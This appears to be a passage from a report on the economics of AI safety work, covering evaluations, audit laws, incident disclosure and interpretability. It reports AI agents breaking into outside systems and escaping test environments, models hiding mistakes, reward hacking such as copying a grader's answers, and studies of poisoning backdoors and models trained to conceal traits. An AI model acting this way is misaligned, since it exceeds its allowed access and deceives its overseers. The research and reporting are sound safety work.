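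The maker of a test may also have little time to profit from it. A published test loses value once its answers get into training data, and even a private test becomes too easy as models improve. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version soon completed it in 6 of 10. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models released that year solved it. The manufacturers surveyed in the 1980s and 1990s relied heavily on lead time, but a lead is worth less when the product is obsolete within months.

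Testing can also hurt the developer that does it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, while a developer that had not tested for deceptive behaviour could have launched on schedule. The harm is clearest for honesty tests, since no customer wants to be misled. A high score on a hacking test, by contrast, may force the developer to restrict the model, but it also makes the model more attractive to companies that want to find security holes in their own networks.

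### Why a developer may prefer an easy test

A developer "passes" a dangerous-capability test when its model fails to do the dangerous thing. The developer can make the test easier to pass by setting a low token limit, allowing only a few attempts, using poor software around the model, or leaving the safeguards on. Each choice can have a legitimate purpose. AISI, for example, openly uses a low token limit for comparison and states that this understates what models can do. But a developer could make the same choice to get a low score, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

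An invented example shows when this temptation arises. Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If a test detects the danger, the developer delays the release and fixes the model, which together cost 40. If the test misses it, the developer loses 20 through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and outsiders suffer harm worth 500. A strict test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models, and a lenient one detects 30 per cent.

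| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected loss | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Everyone's expected loss, including the developer's | 17.6 | 75.2 |

The developer saves 2.4 by choosing the lenient test, and everyone together loses another 57.6. In general, the developer's expected loss is *p*[*qD* + (1 − *q*)*L*], where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* is the chance that the test detects the danger, *D* is the cost of delay and *L* is the developer's own loss from releasing a dangerous model. A stricter test has a higher *q*, which reduces this loss only when *L* is greater than *D*. The example leaves out the cost of testing and false alarms, which would make strict tests even less attractive.

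A developer will want an accurate test if a dangerous release would hurt it more than a delay. That may well be true of a company with a valuable brand and many business customers, but it may not be true of one about to lose a race to market, because each week of delay costs it more.

A vague decision rule gives a developer another way to be lenient. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on what counts as "hardened", which people can reasonably dispute. On tasks set by the testing firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent for both network attack simulations and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52 per cent for evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. However, AISI describes the network that the model broke into as hardened. OpenAI could have defined the word strictly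 to argue for a lower rating, but it chose Critical. That is some evidence against the most cynical view of company testing, though OpenAI would also have had a lot to lose if outsiders had later contradicted it.

### What the developer learns

A developer has good commercial reasons to test its models even if nobody else sees the results, because it is cheaper to find a fault before release than after customers have met it. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safety rules) that earlier testing uncovered, to see whether a change to the model has made them work again. It also runs automated attacks to check that its improvements work. These tests are closely tied to OpenAI's own models and safeguards, so a rival could learn the general method but would still have to find the weaknesses in its own product.

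Elicitation is probably the part of an evaluation whose value a developer can capture most easily. To find out how well a model can attack a network over 15 hours, testers have to learn how to keep the model working productively for that long. The same knowledge helps a developer sell agents that complete long jobs. Elicitation is therefore a case of what Blomquist and colleagues called safety-capability entanglement, and a developer has a reason to keep what it learns secret.

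Developers also benefit from tests that governments pay for. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the government worked directly with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use. The time that testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works against a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The government did not show how much of this improvement came from its own testing, but any help AISI gave was expert work on the developers' products, partly paid for by taxpayers.

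### How tests can make other safety work pay

A credible test can also make a developer's other safety work more profitable. The argument starts from an account of product safety that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

If buyers know how safe each product is and care about it, they will either refuse to buy a dangerous product or insist on paying less for it. An unsafe company also loses its reputation and may face lawsuits and stricter regulation. So a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has a financial reason to make its products safe.

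Askell and colleagues thought that AI buyers would usually be unable to tell how risky a complex machine learning model is, much as a passenger can't inspect aviation software. Buyers who can't judge the risk can't adjust what they will pay for a model, so a developer that spends more on safety doesn't earn more. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor way for buyers to learn about the risk when accidents could be catastrophic or irreversible.

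A trusted test can make safety work profitable, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a model they knew to be safe and 70 for one they knew to be unsafe, and making a model safe costs 10. If buyers can't tell the two apart, they pay the same for both, so a developer that makes its model safe is 10 worse off. Now suppose a test everyone trusts costs 5. The developer of a safe model can charge 100 and has 85 left after paying for the safety work and the test, while the developer of an unsafe one gets 70. Making the model safe and having it tested therefore leaves the developer 15 better off.

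Better evaluations do not solve the problem of harm to outsiders. Askell and colleagues mention a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which could endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. If most of the danger from an AI model falls on people who don't buy it, buyers might pay only 5 more for the safe version. The developer would then refuse to spend 10 on safety, however good the test was.

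The developer may not know how safe its model is either. Askell and colleagues pointed out that an overconfident developer can underinvest in safety by mistake, and that a poorly informed regulator may be too strict or too lax. A good test would help with both problems. It would also make liability more effective, because a developer that knows about a danger can weigh the cost of a lawsuit before releasing the model.

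Askell and colleagues mostly assumed that companies care only about profit. They used this as a worst case, knowing that people who work at AI companies often care about the effects of what they build. A developer may therefore test more than the argument predicts. But they also thought competition would reduce safety spending when being first to market is valuable, and testing takes time.

A test has this effect only if buyers believe it. They have reason to discount a developer's own results, as the conflicting reports about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks suggest. An independent test is more convincing, but not all developers will want one. The developer with the safest model gains most, because the test lets buyers see its advantage. A developer with a less safe model would rather buyers stayed uncertain, so it could be difficult to get the whole industry to agree to pay for a strict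 common test.

### Who pays for evaluations

Governments, donors, developers and the customers of specialist firms all pay for evaluations. Figures for their spending are hard to find, and most cover only small parts of the cost. At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000, but the people who designed the network over five months must have cost far more. Containment also costs money. AISI monitored the models separately during the test, and it has had to investigate an incident during another of its exercises.

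AISI is also a customer. It built Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, an American security company that sells ranges to organisations that test AI. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom scenarios and hosting. Hack The Box, which trains security staff, introduced a similar service in December 2025. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes it as a product for companies, security providers and governments that want to compare AI agents with human experts.

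These businesses show that a test doesn't have to be a public good. A firm that hosts a range can rent out access without revealing the answers, so it can exclude people who don't pay and keep its tasks out of training data. It can also spread the cost of building a test over many customers. A developer that builds a test for its own models can't easily do this, because rivals may not want to show it their unreleased systems. Much of the private value of testing may therefore go to specialists that don't build leading models.

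Philanthropists fund some safety evaluations through non-profits. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and AISI compares METR's estimates with its own figures for hacking. Non-profits can publish results that no customer would pay for, so they suit the parts of testing that mostly benefit people who don't pay for it.

*AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, an older essay by the research organisation Apart, argued that companies could do much more safety work for profit. It contrasted more than $67 billion a year of investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. One reader objected that the larger figure must include a lot of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and the reply accepted this. The comparison therefore probably understates companies' spending on safety, and neither figure shows spending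 on evaluations separately. The essay also warned founders that investors want a profit and may draw a company away from its safety purpose. A testing company faces this risk if its most profitable customers are the ones that want reassuring results.

### Audit laws as a source of demand

A law can create paying customers for evaluations by requiring developers to be tested or by making it costly for them to go without testing. An audit is broader than a single test because the auditor checks whether a developer's procedures, including its tests, meet some standard.

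| Law | Main provision | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them | These duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register before they sell audits of compliance with state law | Signed in September 2026; compulsory from 2029 |
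| California SB 813 | Auditors may apply for a state credential | Signed in September 2026; application rules due by May 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots need independent child safety audits | Signed in September 2026 |

The EU AI Act requires developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It doesn't always require an outside firm, so some of the demand for testing goes to developers' own staff. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training covers more models than the American state laws, whose threshold is ten times higher.

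Illinois creates demand for outside auditors more directly. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed the higher threshold. Only a handful of companies currently meet both conditions. They must publish redacted summaries of the audits and send the full reports to state officials.

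OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, was satisfied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. TechNet and Didech may both be right, because a firm can be able to carry out an audit before anyone has agreed on what makes a good one.

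The Illinois law puts modest financial pressure on developers. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered, and private citizens can't sue under the law. In the earlier example, a fine of this size would add little to the developer's loss from releasing a dangerous model. The published summaries may have more effect if large customers read them before buying.

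According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, each developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets its danger thresholds and uses independent evaluators. The auditor then checks whether the developer has complied, so a developer could write undemanding thresholds, follow them, and get a clean report.

California has mostly regulated the auditors. AB 1405 and SB 813 don't require developers to buy an audit, but SB 813 gives them a reason to want one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that if someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's use of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court might treat the audit as a sign of care, which makes it valuable to the developer. But this could also weaken the incentive to be safe if a superficial audit gave the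 same protection as a thorough one, so the rules on who can call themselves an auditor matter a lot.

Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order telling the state to open its register of auditors in 2027, earlier than planned, although the ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing independent verifiers inside AI companies. A separate California law, SB 1119, creates compulsory demand in a narrower market by requiring child safety audits of companion chatbot operators, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes.

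Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Shea Brown, chief executive of the auditing firm BABL AI, testified in favour of the bill. Audit firms had their own reason to support it. A register of auditors can protect buyers from incompetent ones, but it also gives established firms a credential to advertise and makes it harder for new firms to compete.

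Under AB 1405, auditors can't take on a client if a financial interest would likely impair their objectivity, and they can't assess their own earlier work. An early version of the bill would also have barred them from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer later could still have a reason to be lenient. An audit firm that wants the developer to rehire it the next year has a similar reason.

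## Who gains from evidence of how AI systems go wrong?

Threat-model findings are more general than an audit, which covers one developer's procedures, or a safety evaluation, which scores one model. Evidence about a route to harm usually applies to every system built in a similar way. Once someone publishes a finding, every developer, regulator and user can learn from it, and the people who paid for the research can't charge them. Publication may hurt a developer, because the finding is bad news about the kind of product it sells.

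### Who paid for recent findings and who can use them

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can plant a document. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to corrupt a model, which would become impractical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to make each model produce gibberish when its input contained a particular phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

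The planted examples in the study only made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, and even GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of the largest model tested. But in smaller experiments, planted examples made a model comply with harmful requests, and the number of examples again mattered more than their percentage of the training data.

AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute did this work together, so public bodies and a developer shared the cost. Every developer that trains on web text can respond by checking its data more carefully, so the finding gives Anthropic no advantage over rivals who read the same paper. Attackers can also read it and learn that poisoning a model takes fewer documents than people had thought.

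Outside researchers and OpenAI have built on each other's work on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training OpenAI's GPT-4o further on code with deliberate security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) then produced the same effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, their paper, also reports that training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code.

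Broad misalignment is easier to produce on purpose than by accident. When Wang and colleagues trained models on wrong answers written by people, the models became broadly misaligned only if they were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

Other groups have since built on both studies. At the University of Bonn, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied the internal patterns behind the effect in four models that anyone can download (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single pattern made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) compared three published fixes, one of which retrains the model on 6,000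 examples of secure code.

Outsiders gave OpenAI a free warning about its model. The company had a commercial reason to follow up on the warning, because it lets customers train some of its models further on their own data. When it published a fix, its rivals received that for free as well.

Findings about reward hacking have a more obvious market, because an agent that cheats on a task has not done the customer's work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek technical tasks that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found the grading software's answer file and copied the answers. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

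DeepSeek-V3 exploited shortcuts in only 0.6 per cent of runs. It has the same base model as R1-Zero but then learned mainly by imitation, which suggests that reinforcement learning encourages these exploits, although the two models' later training differed in other ways too. Simple changes, such as removing the grader's files from the agent's workspace, cut exploits by 87.7 per cent without reducing the number of tasks solved. Any company that runs agents can make similar changes. Thaman is an independent researcher, so the developers paid nothing for this advice. The advice doesn't fully solve their problem, because models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder ones.

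Model organisms can become a shared tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden traits, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They varied the training to produce 56 models, which they also trained not to confess. An AI agent then tried to identify each model's trait, in more than 11,000 investigations with 13 different sets of tools. The best tool raised the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 per cent, but the gain largely disappeared on the models hardest to audit.

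Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models, the training data and the investigating agent, so a rival can now compare its own auditing methods without having to make the models itself. But nobody knows how closely these models resemble one that has learned to hide something without anyone intending it, so a method's success on them is only indirect evidence that it would work on such a model.

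### Why bad news can cost the developer that finds it

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) predicts that companies will neglect model organisms, partly because the results could hurt them. The public may hear that a company built a deceptive model without understanding that it did so to prevent deception. Reliable evidence that AI systems can deceive people also makes new regulation more likely. If an accident follows, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because its own research shows it knew of the danger. The research also does little to improve the company's products, since model organisms are usually simpler than its best models.

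A developer can have reason to investigate a danger but not to publish what it finds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a study costs 2 and has an even chance of revealing a danger. If it does, the developer gains 5 by fixing its own product, but publication would cost it 9 in lost sales and stricter rules. If the study finds no danger, the developer gains 3 by publishing that result. A developer that always publishes would lose 2.5 on average, while one that publishes only good news would gain 2. The second developer therefore has reason to do the study, but the public will hear about it only if it finds no danger.

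Keeping quiet is riskier if someone else may reveal the danger. Suppose the developer would lose 9 by publishing voluntarily, but 20 if an outsider exposed both the danger and its silence. It does better to publish if the chance of exposure is above 9/20, or 45 per cent. In general, a developer that cares only about money publishes bad news when *xE* is greater than *A*, where *x* is the chance of exposure, *E* is the loss from exposure and *A* is the loss from publishing voluntarily.

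Research that looks for a danger and finds none could lead to lighter regulation. For example, if capable researchers tried hard to produce a deceptive model through realistic training and failed, governments would have less reason to impose strict rules. A developer that expects this result has more reason to run the study. However, a failure is weaker evidence than a success, which would prove that the danger is possible, because the researchers may only have tried the wrong thing. Readers who know that a company can withhold bad results will also give less weight to its good ones. And lighter regulation would benefit the whole industry, so the developer that paid for the study would capture only part of the gain.

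Developers have other private reasons to publish. Delaney and colleagues thought that a reputation for safety helps a company attract staff and customers. Researchers often want outsiders to see their work, so a company that lets them publish may recruit them more easily. Publishing also gives a developer some influence over future rules. When OpenAI introduced a policy in September 2026 for reporting misbehaviour by its models, it hoped the policy would be a first step towards industry standards, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

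### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI adopted that policy after its agents entered several outside systems without permission. Google, Anthropic and Meta also confirmed that their agents had escaped from test environments, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary of the month's news by the law firm Fladgate. Some of the incidents became public only because someone outside the company reported them, and Reuters covered several of these in *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), published in The Standard.

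| Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then identified its agents as the likely cause |
| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki in the spring | Reuters reported it in September; OpenAI had known and chosen not to disclose it |
| OpenAI agents enter RubyGems, a store of software packages | Third parties reported it, and OpenAI then acknowledged it |
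| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal in June | Australia's prime minister announced it on 23 September |
| OpenAI agents enter systems of US federal agencies | OpenAI disclosed it days after the Australian announcement |
| Six other cases of misbehaviour at OpenAI, the earliest from October 2025 | OpenAI published them on 16 September with its new policy |
| Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta | The companies reported them months afterwards |

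OpenAI volunteered the six cases, including models hiding mistakes from users and uploading files to the internet without permission. But it did so less than three weeks after Reuters revealed the wiki incident. OpenAI said it had not disclosed that incident because it wasn't a security breach and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Its new policy covers such cases because it doesn't require an incident to have harmed anyone, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (The Standard, 2026).

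This timing fits the idea that companies publish bad news when they expect others to expose it, but OpenAI may have had other motives too. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reported OpenAI's argument that its examples could help other developers find the same problems as their systems reached similar capabilities. The newspaper also linked the policy to OpenAI's delayed plan to sell shares to the public, which would give the company another reason to appear open.

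Other developers learned from the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI took most of the blame for it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Once they knew that agents could leave a test environment in this way, they could search their own records for signs of it.

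The law compelled little of this disclosure. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials did not think the Hugging Face attack met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

Disclosure exposed developers to political and legal pressure. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The newsletter *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* covered the Hugging Face attack in the same week as a bill to let the US government suspend dangerous AI development.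 The bill came so soon after the attack that it was probably already in preparation, so it is weak evidence that the attack led to regulation.

There is less sign that customers left. Anthropic's revenue rose 46 per cent, from $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (*The AI Landscape*) to $16.8 billion in the third (thezvi, *AI #190*), when its incidents became public. Revenue might have risen even faster without the bad news, and new models were attracting customers at the same time. Still, these figures suggest that alarmed customers were a smaller threat to Anthropic than one might expect from the argument about negative returns.

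### Did the incidents make this knowledge pay?

Some people in AI safety argue that the Hugging Face attack gave companies a much stronger commercial interest in safety. They reason that a company spends on safety until further spending no longer pays for itself, and that a visible accident makes more spending worthwhile because customers, governments and the company's own managers become more aware of the risks.

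Changes in companies' behaviour are some evidence that they now value knowledge of how AI systems go wrong more than before. OpenAI withheld one model and paused some of its training, and Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents. Such delays and investigations cost money. In August, more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance set up by Nvidia proposed a confidential exchange for reports of agents' failures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

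These reports do not show how much total safety spending changed. None of them compares a company's safety budget before and after July, and a company could have moved staff to the investigations from other safety work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that AI companies already had strong natural incentives to develop AI at a safe pace. Several companies took months to report their incidents, which suggests that any such incentives did less to make them inform others.

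The incidents probably raised the value of some findings much more than others. A developer that learns why its agents leave their test environments may prevent a break-in that would drive customers away. Developers still find it hard to profit from evidence about a danger that no product has yet shown. If visible accidents drive spending, developers may prevent the small, embarrassing ones and then lose much of their commercial reason to study rarer, worse ones.

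### Sharing findings between developers

Developers can share findings with each other without waiting for an accident. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters so that the other could test the underlying models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, in which an AI agent held more than a thousand long simulated conversations with the models. OpenAI's o3 often matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, and every model except o3 was to some degree too ready to flatter or agree with users.

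Bowman and colleagues had more access to Anthropic's models and more experience with them, so they did not aim for precise comparisons. Their praise for o3 is still fairly credible, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor.

In this exchange, each company spent staff time testing the other's models and learned about faults in its own from a tester with little reason to be lenient. Bowman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's results had taught Anthropic about its models' limitations, and that testing OpenAI's models had improved Anthropic's tools. The companies also showed each other their results before publishing, which reduced the risk of a damaging misunderstanding. Publication hurt OpenAI less because it had launched GPT-5 by then and could point out that the new model was much less prone to flattery (OpenAI, 2025). Testing unreleased models would be more useful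 for preventing harm, but it would give a rival much more sensitive information.

Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing companies test each other's models before release. *AI #189*, by thezvi, reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, has offered a prize of $5–20 million for helping AI companies inspect each other. If companies could capture enough of the benefit of such inspections, they would need donors less.

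The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, provides a more regular channel. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed an agreement to share certain kinds of information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists flaws that people could exploit, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum spent about a year working out its scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

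The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which has helped make their models safer. Without an independent count of what they shared, it is hard to tell how much difference the agreement made. The agreement's three categories suit attacks and dangerous abilities better than a finding that a common training method makes models deceptive, although members may share such findings too.

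When developers share a finding privately with each other, it becomes a club good. Members benefit from each other's work, so they have a reason to contribute, and they avoid much of the public alarm that makes bad news damaging. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, argues that company lawyers and press officers may approve sharing research with other developers even when they would not approve publishing it. But users, regulators and developers outside the club don't learn about the danger, and members earn nothing from preventing harm to outsiders.

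Competition law may limit this kind of cooperation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, because coordination could protect the companies that already lead the market.

Security is another limit on sharing. *The AI Landscape* reports that three safety researchers left OpenAI after an investigation into the sharing of infrastructure details with an outside safety organisation. thezvi says OpenAI fired them and gave no good explanation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company in this position is protecting its systems or its reputation.

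The exchange proposed by Nvidia's alliance is also meant to help outsiders. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange could then publish tests and advice for anyone to use. Reports of near misses may be especially valuable because an agent that tries to break a rule and fails rarely makes the news. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting serious incidents so that companies and countries could learn from each other's failures, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Both schemes would depend on companies reporting failures that nobody else has seen, even though these are the failures they can keep quiet about with the least risk.

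## Does interpretability research pay its developers?

Interpretability researchers look inside a model to explain its behavior. For example, they might study why an agent broke into a computer system, when the incident report records only that it did. Developers rarely sell such explanations directly. They profit if the research helps them fix faults or build better models, and people disagree about how often it does.

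### How an interpretability tool works

As a language model processes text, each of its artificial neurons produces a number called its activation. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can read these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

The simplest tool is a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) illustrates with an imaginary three-neuron model. A researcher runs many texts about cats through the model and averages the activations, which gives a direction that stands for cats, (0.8, 0, 0.35). To check a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in that average and adds the results. A text with activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.86 and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so the model is probably representing cats only in the first. A developer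 could look for deception the same way if it had reliable examples of deception to average.

A probe finds only the concepts a researcher thought to look for. To find others, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Each feature is a combination of neurons that ideally stands for one concept. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

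Amodei also gave an example of how features work together:

1. A user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and researchers record which features become active.
2. They trace the connections between features. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".
3. They test whether the "Texas" feature really causes the answer by changing it. If they replace it with a "California" feature and the explanation is right, the model should answer "Sacramento".
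4. They can then use the feature to monitor the model, by raising an alarm whenever it is active, or to steer the model, by making it stronger or weaker.

The third step matters because a feature can be active during an answer without causing it. Amplifying a feature can have a strong effect. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

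These tools are less reliable than the Dallas example suggests. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model got different features, and that a feature labelled "God" might activate on text with no logical connection to religion. In practical jobs such as lie detection, feature maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, gave a more hopeful account. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his example of a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that models pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata found that the neuron responds to pointed things in general. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now thinks that about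 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, and he estimates about 90 per cent for a newer model. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work solid but warned that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, worries that neurons with individually harmless meanings could still do something harmful in combination.

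Developers may profit from interpretability tools well before the tools can do what safety researchers most want, which is to certify that a model has no hidden aims. Certification requires a nearly complete picture of the model, and much of its benefit goes to outsiders. An engineer looking for the cause of a known fault needs only a good clue, and the engineer's employer gains most from it.

### Why is interpretability so popular?

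Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on taking models apart to see how they function. Interpretability also makes up a large share of the safety papers that companies publish.

In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a writer called plex thought that AI developers had a second, commercial motive for interpretability research. plex compared it to the space race, on which the United States spent 4.4 per cent of its federal budget at the peak. That figure surprised plex until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes very similar technology to landing one on a Soviet city. In the case of AI, engineers who can see where a model's internals are inefficient can improve them and can also judge more accurately whether a new design is better.

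plex's evidence was Hyena, a design meant to replace attention, the part of a language model that compares each word with the others. The cost of attention grows with the square of the length of the text, so a cheaper substitute could be very valuable. Hyena's designers wrote that tests from interpretability research had informed their work. One commenter doubted that Hyena was any good, since papers announcing cheaper kinds of attention often disappoint.

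Another commenter argued that the army gained less from the moon programme than the analogy implies, because less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, a similar amount went on spacecraft of little military use, and NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets. One reply was that NASA's budget would still have been much smaller if its work had not overlapped with national security. Either way, the analogy can suggest a motive for AI companies but can't establish that they have one.

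Several commenters thought that interpretability was popular for other reasons. One believed that it had not yet led to any major advance in capabilities that would not have happened anyway. This commenter thought researchers like the field because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, which much of the work that might align a superhuman system does not. Others said that young researchers who study the insides of models learn skills that well-paid machine learning jobs require, and that companies already know how to judge such work. A company might also hope that some of the interpretability researchers it hires will later move to capabilities. One participant doubted that Google DeepMind hired them for this reason but found it plausible for Anthropic's junior posts.

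A large pool of able applicants with ready-made projects lowers the cost of interpretability research. That can lead a company to hire them even if it captures only a small share of the value of their work, though the supply of researchers doesn't by itself explain why a company would pay them.

Some participants thought that interpretability had already helped capabilities in a way that was hard to see. One compared the work of Chris Olah, a founder of the field and of Anthropic, with a popular linear algebra textbook. The textbook has taught many leading researchers to think more clearly, though nobody can name an AI system that it made possible. Someone replied that companies tend to neglect benefits like this, which people often provide out of love for the work.

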